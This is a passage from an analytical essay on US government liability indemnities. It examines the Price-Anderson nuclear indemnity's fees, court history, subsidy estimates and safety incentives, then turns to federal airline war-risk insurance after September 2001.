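At the AEC's odds, the fee was far too high. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a $500 million claim has an expected cost of $500 a year, and the owner of the larger reactor would have paid 180 times that. But those odds were for the worst accident the analysts could construct. An accident that did $560 million of damage, a twelfth as much, would have used up the whole indemnity, and smaller releases of radiation are presumably more likely than the largest. Any damage above $60 million would have cost the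 government something. The table's break-even points ignore these partial claims, so they make the fee look somewhat more adequate than it was.

The fees were too small to build up much of a reserve. In early 1979 the country had 70 licensed plants with about 50,000 megawatts of electrical capacity, or roughly 150,000 thermal megawatts. At the 1957 rate, together they would have paid about $4.5 million a year, so it would have taken more than a century to collect enough to cover one full claim.

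### Foreign reactors and the plan for government plants

When the act passed, other countries were ahead in generating nuclear electricity. The Soviet Union began supplying power from a small reactor at Obninsk in June 1954, two months before the law that opened the American industry. Britain opened a much larger station, Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for British bombs, in October 1956, a few months after the first indemnity bill failed. The first large American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. The Soviet and British governments owned their plants, and the AEC owned the reactor at Shippingport.

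In 1956 members of Congress who feared falling behind proposed a more direct remedy than insurance, a bill for the AEC itself to build large demonstration reactors of several designs. Senator Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield of California sponsored it. The Senate passed the bill, but the House narrowly rejected it that July. Opponents saw it as the beginning of a federal electricity business. Private utilities then supplied about 65 percent of the country's electric service, and many had long resented federal competitors such as the Tennessee Valley Authority.

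The race with the Soviet Union had helped to justify the government monopoly of 1946. Ten years later it was again an argument for government ownership, because a government that wants reactors quickly can order them itself without offering an indemnity. The liability problem arose because Congress wanted private owners. Government ownership did not settle how to treat victims, however. Kelly, the insurers' lawyer, pointed out in 1956 that people living near AEC plants were "inadequately protected," since they could claim only under a general law on suing the government, which left the government many defenses.

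The statute gives foreign rivalry little weight. Its opening clause has two purposes, protecting the public and encouraging "the development of the atomic energy industry," in the interest of the general welfare and "the common defense and security." The last phrase is the closest the act comes to mentioning a rival. Later official accounts keep the same two purposes. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC, describes them as compensating victims and removing barriers to private participation. Fear of losing a race may have made some members of Congress more willing to vote for the act, but it does not explain why they chose indemnity, since the members who argued most strongly from that fear wanted public reactors.

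### The Supreme Court's account

In 1973 two organizations and 40 people who lived near nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina sued to strike down the liability limit. The trial court ruled for them in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). It held that the limit allowed the destruction of property without compensation and placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. The judge also thought that the limit tended to encourage carelessness.

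The Supreme Court reversed the district court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (1978). Chief Justice Burger wrote that within a decade of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress had concluded that private development under federal licensing would best serve the national interest. In his account, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 then removed "economic impediments" to private nuclear power and provided compensation for the public. Burger treated the act's $560 million liability limit as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. He conceded that the figure was arbitrary in one sense, but said the same was true of any other figure based on such uncertain quantities. He gave weight to how unlikely an accident exceeding the limit was, and to Congress's promise to take whatever action was necessary if one happened.

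Burger gave two reasons for rejecting the claim that the liability limit encouraged carelessness. The limit left the licensing process unchanged, and an accident could still ruin the utility, because "the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest damages." The second reason is stronger for the reactor's owner than for its suppliers, which could lose a customer but not the plant.

The opinion is often a starting point for the claim that the act made private nuclear power possible. The court had to consider causation because the neighbors could sue over the plants only if the plants probably would not exist without the act. The trial judge had found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power could not finish and operate its plants without the limit, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The finding rested largely on what company officials had told Congress in 1956 and 1957 and again in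 1975. A Duke Power executive also testified at the trial.

Two features of the case weaken it as evidence. First, neither side had much reason to attack the industry's testimony as a whole, because the neighbors needed the causal link in order to sue and the act's defenders needed much the same claim to show that the limit served a purpose. Second, the court set aside the argument that the government would have built reactors itself if Congress had not passed the act. Burger called this "speculation" and said that it did not matter, because private companies were in fact operating the plants. That was enough to decide who could sue, but the alternative matters for judging what the indemnity achieved, because government plants might have supplied the same electricity.

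Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the outcome but thought the causal link was too weak for the neighbors to sue at all. He wrote that the harms they complained of, warmer lakes and low-level radiation, had no direct connection with a rule about paying for accidents.

### Whether the indemnity brought firms in

The Congressional Research Service writes that people "generally asserted" in the 1950s that commercial nuclear power would require liability limits. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* (2024) goes further, saying that many suppliers likely would not have entered the industry without them. Both claims seem to come largely from the companies' testimony. The witnesses had a reason to overstate their reluctance, because they were asking the committee for a benefit it could grant.

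The companies' conduct before the act is only weak evidence against the testimony. In May 1956 the AEC issued construction permits for two large private plants, Commonwealth Edison's Dresden in Illinois and Consolidated Edison's Indian Point in New York. The owners were committing money more than a year before they had any assurance of federal protection. But a reactor without fuel cannot release radiation, and the companies could build for several years while they waited for Congress. If Congress had rejected the indemnity, they could still have refused to load the fuel.

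Utilities bought few reactors in the six years after the act passed in 1957. The turning point came in December 1963, when Jersey Central Power and Light chose a General Electric reactor for its Oyster Creek plant at a fixed price. Utilities then ordered large numbers of reactors in 1966 and 1967. The indemnity was in place throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Manufacturers' prices and the larger size of the new plants are more likely explanations, though the boom may still have required the indemnity.

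Other federal help also involved much more cash than the indemnity. GAO (1979) judged that the financial risks of developing commercial nuclear power had required federal participation, with the aim of eventually handing the technology to a self-supporting industry. The Department of Energy put federal development spending at $8.6 billion for fiscal years 1950 to 1978, or roughly $300 million a year. GAO noted that the total might be $1.1 billion higher because the department had left out some research and management costs. If 70 large reactors each had a 1 in 5,556 chance per year of a full claim, the expected cost of their indemnities would be $6.3 million a year, about a fiftieth of average development spending. This comparison omits the value of the liability cap and does not show which form of help mattered more to company boards, but it makes it hard to credit the industry's growth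 to the indemnity alone.

In August 1987 the government's authority to sign new indemnity agreements lapsed for a year, which came close to testing whether firms would work without the act. Existing power plants kept their protection, but contractors at the government's own nuclear sites had to decide whether to renew. The University of California signed new contracts to run the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories, where the alternative was to close them. EG&G renewed at the Nevada Test Site and Associated Universities at Brookhaven. General Electric refused a contract to develop a nuclear power system, which a senator cited in the debate on extending the act. Brown, whose study was for contractors, reports this refusal, but also that some congressional staff observed that a major contractor had been willing to work without the act.

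The contractors who signed still had some protection, because the new laboratory contracts included an older, less complete form of indemnity for unusually dangerous defense work. Some organizations accepted weaker protection than they had asked for, while at least one large manufacturer would not. The episode does not show what a private utility would have done in 1957 with no protection at all.

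Foreign experience raises the same difficulty. Brown lists Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland among the countries that now place no limit on nuclear liability, and all four have had nuclear power stations. These countries would be evidence against the American companies' claim only if owners and suppliers had invested while liability was unlimited and the suppliers had shared that liability.

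The companies' testimony is most believable for manufacturers, which had large assets at stake and other products to sell. It supports a ceiling on liability, or indemnity above the private layer, but not necessarily the price charged. *Senate Report 109-99*, written for the 2005 extension, says Congress recognized that the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive. The federal fee was far below that level. A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, running 80 percent of the time, would produce about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A fee ten times higher, $900,000, would have cost about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A utility willing to build a reactor at the lower fee is unlikely to have abandoned it at the higher one.

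## How large the nuclear subsidy is and what it does to safety

Congress has since phased out the $500 million federal indemnity of 1957. Each reactor owner now buys private liability insurance, $375 million of it in 2010. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess through a payment called a retrospective premium, which was capped at $117.5 million per reactor in 2010, including legal costs. The figures come from *Nuclear Power* (Koplow 2011), a study of subsidies written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The subsidy now comes from damage beyond these two layers, for which the industry owes nothing and pays no premium.

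For one reactor in one year, the subsidy in the strict sense is the expected loss above the liability limit C:

subsidy = sum of p(L) × (L − C), over every accident whose damage L is greater than C

Suppose a reactor has one chance in 100,000 each year of doing $20 billion of damage and one in a million of doing $200 billion, and the limit is $10 billion. The smaller accident adds $100,000 a year to the subsidy and the larger one adds $190,000, for a total of $290,000. In the wide sense, the subsidy is the premium for unlimited cover minus the premium for cover up to the limit. With a risk load of 400 percent, this subsidy would be $1.45 million a year.

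Two-thirds of that subsidy comes from a kind of accident that has never been observed, and no insurer sells unlimited cover, so researchers have had to estimate both premiums.

### Inferring rare accidents from the price of ordinary insurance

Insurers sell cover for the first layer of damage, and the price reflects their estimate of the risk. In the early 1970s the insurance expert Herbert Denenberg assumed that $580 of every $1,000 in premium went toward claims. If $1,000 bought $1 million of cover, the premium implied about one accident every 1,700 reactor-years. Denenberg multiplied that rate by $40 billion of damage per accident to get a subsidy of about $23.5 million per reactor per year. The method assumes that every accident would be a catastrophe, though most would be small.

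Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, replaced the single accident with a curve. They chose a standard shape, the log-logistic distribution, in which the yearly chance that damage exceeds L million dollars is:

1 / (1 + eᵃ × Lᵇ)

Two facts are enough to find a and b, and *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (Horst 2006), a doctoral dissertation, lists the two that Dubin and Rothwell used. The first is that in 1984 the average operator paid $400,000 for cover of off-site damage between $1 million and $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell took 70 percent of that, $280,000, as the insurers' expected claims. The second is the NRC's estimate that a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of off-site property damage, had a 1 in 1.25 million chance per reactor-year. With a and b chosen to match both numbers, the curve gives the probabilities of the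 losses in between.

Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the liability limit was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988. In 1998 the economists Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes published a correction showing that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. The corrected subsidies were $13.3 million before 1982 and $2.3 million after the 1988 increase, in 1985 dollars.

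Horst found that both papers had also left a factor out of the formula for the curve's density, which made their subsidy estimates much too large. His own estimates were $33,000 before 1988 and $3,000 after.

His figures are easy to check. The two facts require a to be about 2.61 and b about 1.24, so eᵃ is about 13.6. The expected loss above the limit is the area under the curve between the limit and the worst case. With a limit of $560 million and a worst case of $10 billion, the area is:

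(560^−0.24 − 10,000^−0.24) / (0.24 × 13.6) = (0.219 − 0.110) / 3.26 = 0.033

That is $0.033 million, or $33,000 a year.

A rougher argument that does not depend on the curve also rules out the original estimate of $60 million a year. An insurer that expects $280,000 of claims a year, and would owe its full $160 million after any large accident, must expect large accidents no more than about once in 570 years. Even if every one did the full $10 billion of damage, the loss above a $560 million limit would average only $16.5 million a year. The corrected estimate of $13.3 million is below this ceiling, but reaching it would require nearly every large accident to be close to the worst case, which contradicts the NRC's odds for the worst case.

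Solving the two equations again with different inputs shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Subsidy with a $560 million limit | Subsidy with a $7.15 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed by Horst | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Insurers' expected claims doubled | $39,000 | $3,000 |
| Worst accident ten times as likely | $210,000 | $26,000 |
| Worst accident does $500 billion of damage | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

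Doubling the insurers' expected claims barely changes the estimated subsidy, although the method was supposed to rely mainly on the price of insurance. Raising the worst case from $10 billion to $500 billion multiplies the subsidy by about 45 under the old limit and by about 400 under the newer one. The multiple is larger under the newer limit of $7.15 billion because a $10 billion worst case leaves little damage above that limit to subsidize.

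The $10 billion figure is also hard to defend as a worst case, because it counted only property damage outside the plant and left out deaths and illness. Earth Track, Koplow's research firm, calculates that the lowest official estimate of Fukushima's cleanup costs is more than 15 times the whole American insurance pool.

Horst distrusted the curve because it implies a 6.8 percent chance per reactor-year of an accident that does more than $1 million of damage off-site, or about seven such accidents a year among a hundred reactors. He therefore built a variant that fixes the yearly chance of any such accident at 0.057 percent. It gives a subsidy of $239,000 before 1988, or $5.1 million if the worst accident does $500 billion of damage. Under the 2003 limit, the $5.1 million subsidy falls to about $3.4 million.

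Heyes had by then rejected this approach, including his own paper. In the magazine Regulation (2002), he called the two published estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed." Both estimates assume that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly. Heyes thought insurers were as ignorant of those odds as regulators were.

He may have been too harsh on insurers' estimates of how often accidents happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of the industry's record found that the insurers' estimate was closer. But core damage usually stays inside the plant, and an insurer whose policy ends at $160 million has little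 reason to study accidents that cause $100 billion in damage.

### Estimates built from accident studies

The alternative is to take accident probabilities and damage directly from engineers' models. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of a 2008 study of nuclear power, took the probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a Department of Energy scenario for a plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million, and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, under 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even a $6 million premium would have raised that cost by only 1 percent.

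The published estimate of $600,000 a year does not follow from the published inputs. An accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years has an expected cost of $15,000 a year. To reach $600,000, such an accident would have to happen about once in 830,000 years. That is close to the once-in-a-million odds that the chapter gives for a severe fire at Surry, so the printed frequency may be a slip. The estimate also omits a risk load, although the analysts defined the subsidy as a difference between premiums. A load of 160 to 400 percent would raise the estimate to between $1.6 million and $3 million, still under 1 percent of generating cost.

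Koplow complained that the budget analysts gave too little detail to judge their estimate. He also described a 2008 French study by Karine Fiore, who put the subsidy in France at no more than 3.3 million euros per reactor-year. He suspected her figure left out some risks, such as attacks on a plant and accidents involving stored fuel.

Koplow's own range for the United States is 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, a large reactor producing 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year would receive between $7 million and $175 million annually. The top of the range comes from Heyes, whom Koplow cites as estimating 0.5 to 2.5 cents. That is weak support, because Heyes's article gives a range of 0.5 to 30 cents and presents it as a personal view. That range also doesn't match the article's per-reactor estimates, the largest of which is $33 million in 2001 dollars, or about half a cent per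 kilowatt-hour.

If a subsidy of $175 million per reactor-year equals the expected loss alone, a $500 billion accident would have to occur about once in 2,900 reactor-years, or once every 29 years among a hundred reactors. If the subsidy also includes a risk load of 400 percent, the implied rate falls to one such accident in about 140 years across the industry, which is less obviously wrong.

| Estimate | Basis | Subsidy per reactor-year |
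|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | Premiums and a $10 billion worst case | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) | The same, with corrected insurance terms | $13.3 million, then $2.3 million (1985 dollars) |
| Horst (2006) | The same, with a corrected formula | $33,000, then $3,000 (1985 dollars) |
| Horst (2006), variant | Rarer accidents and a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million, then $3.4 million (1985 dollars) |
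| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | Engineering studies, without a risk load | $600,000 |
| Koplow (2011) | A range drawn from earlier work | About $7 million to $175 million |

The high early estimates rest on mistakes, and the very low ones assume too small a worst case. Among the rest, a few hundred thousand to several million dollars a year looks more defensible than tens of millions, though a tenfold error in the probability of a large release would change that.

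Koplow's best argument for a larger estimate is that companies would probably not have fought for half a century to keep the liability limit if it were worth so little. He suggests that the limit also lowers the interest rates that lenders charge. This seems right, but like the companies of 1957, today's owners may value protection far above the expected loss because a single accident could ruin them. Their intense lobbying shows that they value the limit highly, but it is poor evidence of how much damage the public should expect to bear.

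### How a cap changes the choice of care

An operator decides how much to spend on preventing accidents. Let x be that spending, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident and B the loss that the operator would itself bear. It does best for itself by choosing the x that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × B

The public would prefer that the operator choose x based on the whole damage rather than B. The operator ignores any loss that falls on someone else, so it doesn't buy precautions that are worthwhile only because they reduce that loss.

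Suppose an accident at a nuclear plant would do $10 billion of damage to its neighbors and destroy the plant, a $2 billion loss to its owner. With no special precautions, the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 500. A backup cooling system for $2 million a year would cut that to 1 in 1,000. Adding better training for another $3 million a year would cut it to 1 in 2,000. The table shows the owner's expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, under five arrangements. Where liability is limited, the limit is $1 billion.

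| Arrangement | No precautions | Cooling system | Cooling system and training | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, and the owner pays everything | 24 | 14 | 11 | Both |
| Liability limit | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Cooling system |
| Liability limit, with the plant insured at a flat premium (not counted) | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | Neither |
| Government cover above the limit at a flat $18 million | 24 | 23 | 24.5 | Cooling system |
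| Government cover above the limit at half its expected cost, rated by care | 15 | 9.5 | 8.75 | Both |

The flat premium of $18 million equals the full expected loss above the limit for a plant without precautions, so the government provides no subsidy. The owner skips the training because it would pay $18 million with or without it. The last arrangement charges only half of the expected loss, which is a subsidy, but the premium falls from $9 million to $2.25 million as the plant becomes safer, so the owner buys both precautions. Whether the premium responds to the owner's conduct affects care more than whether it covers the full cost.

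Raising the old fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts would therefore have reduced the subsidy without making any existing reactor safer. Heyes drew a related conclusion about the present system, arguing that any government help for the nuclear industry should come as a lump sum that leaves the incentives for safe operation unchanged.

Under the present rules, the owner pays a smaller share of public damage than the liability limit suggests. Private insurers pay the first layer, and the owner then owes the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. On the 2010 figures, an owner whose reactor did $500 billion of damage would owe $117.5 million, or about 0.02 percent of the damage, for each reactor it owned.

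The size of the subsidy puts a ceiling on the harm from any carelessness it encourages. If the expected damage that falls on others is $600,000 a year per reactor, as the budget analysts estimate, the precautions an owner wrongly skips cannot be worth more than that to those people. On that estimate, the liability limit gives little reason to worry about carelessness. At the top of Koplow's range, the ceiling is $175 million a year per reactor.

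### Evidence from American reactors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC told plant owners to install several safety systems, including computer displays that show operators the plant's condition. It set no common deadline, so owners could install a system early at a high price or wait for other companies to bring the price down. Their timing is some evidence of what motivates them.

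Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modeled that choice. They assumed that the new systems would cut an average reactor's yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent and would cost the first buyers $17 million. They then varied the retrospective premium and the discount an owner would receive for installing the systems. The table shows how many years the owner in the model would wait.

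| Retrospective premium per reactor | No discount | 10 percent discount | 30 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million (the rule at the time) | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.64 |
| $65 million | 3.58 | 2.88 | 1.65 |
| $105 million | 3.43 | 2.35 | 0.54 |

Multiplying every owner's premium by 21 shortens the wait by less than five months. In an industry of 100 similar reactors, 99 of every 100 bills would follow an accident at another reactor, so an owner that cuts its own accident risk by a tenth lowers its chance of paying by only about a tenth of 1 percent. A discount for installing the systems has a much larger effect, though the 30 percent column probably exaggerates it, since the systems were supposed to reduce the owner's risk by only 10 percent. The results also come from assumed numbers, not observed behavior.

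The same economists did study observed behavior, and found that companies installed the new displays sooner if their plants had more equipment failures and operator errors serious enough to shut a reactor for over 72 hours. *Risk and reactor safety systems adoption* (Dubin and Rothwell 1989), a later article, also looked for an effect of location. According to Horst, it found that owners of less reliable plants again acted sooner, but it did not find that owners of plants in densely populated areas did.

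The model of care predicts this, because an unreliable plant costs its owner money whenever it shuts down, while most of the extra damage that an accident would do near a city lies above the liability limit. But the evidence is thin. The NRC negotiated a schedule with each plant, so the timing may partly reflect its priorities, and a study that finds no effect of population may have had too few plants to detect one. A better test would compare the same plants before and after 1988, when the liability limit rose more than tenfold, but safety rules tightened nationwide in the same decade, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. Heyes reviewed the subject in 2002 and found little or no hard evidence on whether the limit makes reactors less safe.

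Private insurers counteract some of the carelessness their cover might encourage. In 1987 American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, could cut a reactor's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent, depending on its safety rating. Trout reports that the rating, which the pool bases on its own inspections, agrees fairly well with the NRC's findings and with a largely confidential industry index.

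The money at stake is small, however. The average premium in 1987 was about $800,000, and the best and worst reactors differed by at most $400,000 a year, which would not pay for a $17 million system within forty years. The retrospective premium has no such adjustment. A Senate bill of the mid-1980s would have let the NRC charge less for safer plants, and Dubin and Rothwell regretted that Congress dropped the idea with the rest of the bill.

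### Licensing, the owner's own plant and bankruptcy

Defenders of the limit answer that the NRC, not the fear of lawsuits, keeps reactors safe. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment in which federal safety regulation suddenly and permanently tightened. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied how the risk of unplanned shutdowns fell afterward. These shutdowns matter for safety because most begin with an emergency stop that puts extreme stress on the equipment. The liability limit rose only from $560 million to about $660 million before the large increase of 1988, so safety improvements before then probably owe little to greater liability. They may have come from stricter inspection or from owners' alarm at the accident.

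In Horst's model, a liability limit can even make plants safer. Suppose the invented plant earns $10 million a year before paying for precautions and accidents. If its owner had to bear every loss, its lowest possible cost would be $11 million a year, and it would close. With the limit, an inspector could order both worthwhile precautions, and the plant would stay open because its owner would pay only $6.5 million in total. The neighbors would still bear $4.5 million a year of expected damage. This works only if the inspector knows which precautions are worthwhile and can see whether the owner has taken them.

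Heyes doubted that regulators could do this without practically running the plants themselves. He cited testimony from a 1990s Canadian lawsuit over a similar limit. Ralph Winter, an economist for the plaintiffs, presented an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro as evidence that regulation left the company discretion over safety and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending. Winter was sure that the limit made accidents more likely but refused to say by how much.

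The owner's losses are a more direct answer, and Burger relied on them in the 1978 Supreme Court case. At Three Mile Island, the owner's losses were far larger than the public's. The NRC puts the insurers' payments for claims and lawsuits at about $71 million. Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup of the damaged reactor at $1 billion, though Horst cites a later newspaper figure of $433 million. The owner, General Public Utilities, also arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. Regulatory penalties are small by comparison. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, while replacement power and repairs reportedly cost it hundreds of millions.

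An owner does not bear all of these losses. From May 1980 state regulators let General Public Utilities charge its customers for replacement power, and after October 1985 customers also helped pay for the cleanup. Owners can also insure their plants. Koplow added up the insurance that Constellation Energy carried for its own property and lost business and applied it to a proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The total was $6.5 billion, about 14 times what that reactor would contribute toward damage to the public. About half of the total covers only terrorism, but the rest is still about seven times the reactor's contribution.

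The owner's loss is also the same however much harm the public suffers. A meltdown destroys the reactor whether the containment building fails or holds, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. The risk of losing the plant therefore gives an owner good reason to prevent a meltdown, but much less reason to pay for a stronger containment building, a site farther from a city or anything else that would only reduce the harm to neighbors after the reactor is lost.

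A liability limit saves the owner less if a huge accident would bankrupt it anyway. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the victims would go partly unpaid even without a limit. Suppose the owner of the invented plant has $4 billion of other assets. Without a limit it would pay $4 billion of the $10 billion in damage. A $1 billion limit would save it $3 billion in an accident that has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, which averages $6 million a year. The usual formula gives $18 million because it counts the full $10 billion. Horst argues that most estimates exaggerate the owner's benefit in this way. He adds that if a plant would close under heavier liability, the benefit cannot exceed the profit that the limit allows it to earn.

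The possibility of bankruptcy reduces the subsidy to the owner but not the expected damage to the public, which is the same whether victims go unpaid because of a statute or because the owner has run out of money. For accidents of moderate size, victims may be better off under the present law than under ordinary bankruptcy, because they can draw on money from every reactor owner in the country. According to GAO figures that Koplow cites, separate limited-liability companies owned nearly 30 percent of American reactors in 2004. Such a company may have few assets besides the plant. The insurance pool requires their parent companies to guarantee the retrospective premiums, but no court had tested those guarantees.

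The bankruptcy argument for the limit is also weaker than it looks, because a government can require insurance as a condition of the license, as it already does for the first layer. Insurers would then have to pay claims that the owner could not, and would have a reason to inspect the plant and charge more for a dangerous one. How much cover they would sell at a price owners could afford is uncertain. Koplow takes the large policies on the plants themselves as a sign that price partly explains the limit on private cover. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because an insurer knows in advance what a reactor is worth but not what harm to the surrounding land and people would cost.

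## Airline war-risk insurance after 2001: a premium capped by statute

Before September 2001 airlines bought war-risk insurance privately and cheaply. The 14 largest American carriers together paid about $12 million a year, by GAO's estimate, roughly what the owners of 15 reactors had paid for ordinary liability insurance in 1987. Insurers charged separately only for the risk to the aircraft. The airline's main liability policy included war-risk cover for third parties, meaning people and property on the ground.

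Insurers could change or cancel war-risk cover on seven days' notice. After the attacks of September 11, insurers around the world canceled the third-party cover, then offered to restore it with lower limits at a much higher price. They asked for 5 cents per $100 of fleet value to insure the aircraft and $1.25 per boarding passenger for liability. An airline with $20 billion of aircraft and 80 million boardings a year would have owed $10 million for the aircraft and $100 million for liability. For the 14 largest carriers, the yearly bill rose to about $719 million, 60 times the old one.

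An airline without enough third-party cover risked breaking its leases, and many airports wanted proof of insurance before a plane could land. Toronto's main airport required up to US$1 billion of cover for damage on the ground, according to the trade magazine Canadian Underwriter. The magazine also cited a newspaper report that two of Japan's largest airlines had admitted flying without adequate cover. Rice and Fitzpatrick write in *Terrorism and the Aviation Industry* that carriers would have had to shut down without government intervention. The Japanese case suggests that some would have kept flying without enough cover until a lessor or an airport stopped them.

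### The program before 2001

The federal government had been able to insure airlines against war since 1951, when Congress authorized it during the Korean War. Private insurers could cancel on 48 hours' notice, and the airlines flying military supplies worried that they would.

Almost all the insurance the FAA issued in the decades before 2001 was free cover for flights that the Defense Department ordered. It sold policies for a premium on only 67 flights between 1975 and early 1997, more than half of them during the Gulf conflict of 1990 and 1991. Before each sale, the president had to find that the service was necessary to American foreign policy. The flight also had to be international or between places outside the United States, and the cover lasted 60 days unless the president renewed the finding.

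The price of these policies rose with the danger. The FAA collected about $605,000 for 36 flights during the Gulf conflict, or about $16,800 each. One airline's private premium went from $210 a flight before the conflict to more than $54,000 after it began. The government's average price was about 80 times that airline's peacetime rate and a third of its wartime rate. The FAA clearly did not hold premiums at their peacetime level, but the flights were not alike, so the comparison cannot show whether it charged enough.

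Terrorism had already tested the program in September 1970, when hijackers destroyed a Pan Am Boeing 747 in Cairo. The government reportedly carried about 40 percent of the war-risk insurance on the plane. A federal court ruled in 1973 that the airline's ordinary insurers had to pay instead, because the hijacking was not an act of war. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that the small group responsible lacked the attributes of a sovereign power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling reduced the need for a lasting federal role in insuring against hijacking and terrorism.

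### The stabilization act of September 2001

President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on September 22, 2001. Most of its money, $5 billion, went to cash grants for business lost because of the attacks. A separate title dealt with insurance.

One provision allowed the government to refund the increase in an airline's premiums. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 443—Insurance* (2011), officials measured the increase against what the airline had paid for comparable flights from September 4 to 10, the week before the attacks. Congress provided no new money for the refunds, so they came out of the FAA's small insurance fund and covered only 30 days. The FAA paid $68 million to 183 carriers, including $58 million to the 14 largest.

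An increase of $707 million a year comes to $58 million over 30 days, so taxpayers bore the whole rise in the large airlines' premiums for that month. An airline that expected a full refund had little reason to bargain with its insurer. GAO checked the FAA's calculations for the large carriers but did not assess whether the insurers' new prices were reasonable.

Congress also let the government insure domestic flights, not just foreign routes, if private cover was unavailable on reasonable terms and the president found the service necessary to air commerce or national security. Bush made that finding on September 23. Governments in several countries offered similar help, and the trade magazine FlightGlobal reports that they supplied the cover free or for no more than commercial insurers had previously charged.

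In a less noticed change, Congress repealed an older clause that had set a minimum price for government reinsurance. The clause had barred the government from reinsuring an insurance company for less than the company charged its own customers, or for less than the government charged on similar risks.

The third form of help was a liability limit. If terrorists attacked an airliner in the next 180 days, the transportation secretary could certify that the airline was a victim. The airline would then owe third parties at most $100 million, and the government would owe the rest. Congress later extended this protection many times. Victims are better off under it than under the nuclear law because they can claim damages above the limit from the treasury. Airlines paid nothing for the protection, but it was less dependable than an insurance policy because the secretary would decide case by case,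 after an attack, whether to grant it.

Congress limited the airlines' liability for the September 11 attacks to the insurance they had carried. PropertyCasualty360's *Air Transport Act Leaves Questions For Insurers* (2001) put that coverage at a reputed $1.5 billion per aircraft.

The FAA's exposure grew quickly. In early 2003 it reported up to $113 billion of cover for 71 carriers, against a fund of about $194 million. A single carrier's claim could range from $500 million to $4 billion.

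### The cap of November 2002

Congress capped the price in the Homeland Security Act, signed on November 25, 2002. The act required the transportation secretary to extend the airlines' existing third-party policies on terms no worse than those of June 19, 2002, and to add cover for aircraft, passengers and crew at the limits each airline already carried. The premium for this added cover had to be "comparable to" the third-party premium, and the total could not exceed twice the third-party premium of June 2002.

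The cost of insuring an airline's planes therefore depended on the price of its third-party cover. For example, two airlines might each have paid the FAA $2 million for third-party cover in June 2002, one with old aircraft worth $1 billion and the other with new aircraft worth $10 billion. At the insurers' rate after the attacks, war-risk cover for the aircraft alone would have cost the first airline $500,000 and the second $5 million. The cap limited each airline's total FAA premium for all its war-risk cover to $4 million.

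Read literally, the statute also capped the premium as a dollar amount, not a rate, so an airline that bought more planes or flew more dangerous routes kept the same ceiling as long as its policy remained in force. Consumer prices rose by roughly 30 percent between mid-2002 and mid-2013, which lowered the ceiling in real terms.

The older rule that premiums should reflect risk "to the extent practical" stayed in the statute. For an airline at its cap, the FAA could use that rule to lower the premium but not to raise it. The agency said the cap affected most of the premiums it collected.

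The federal policies paid losses in full up to the limit, with no deductible. They covered war, terrorism, strikes, riots, vandalism and seizure by a foreign government. They also covered nuclear detonations and damage in a war between major powers, whereas private third-party cover excludes nuclear damage and ends automatically if such a war breaks out. Comparing federal and private premiums therefore understates what the airlines received.

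By the time Congress set the cap, part of the private market had already recovered. *Terrorism and Insurance Markets* (Gron and Sykes, 2003) reports that insurers were ready to sell substantial cover for ground damage again a little more than six months after the attacks. In February 2002 the insurer AIG was urging the FAA to stop selling its own policies. Airlines had planned to set up their own insurer, but cheap federal cover removed much of the reason to, and as of July 2003 they had not done so.

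### What the airlines paid for

In January 2014 the program insured 44 carriers, which accounted for 99 percent of American airlines' passenger traffic. Policy limits ranged from $100 million to $4 billion per occurrence and totaled $68 billion. The government would owe that total only if every insured airline had a maximum loss at once.

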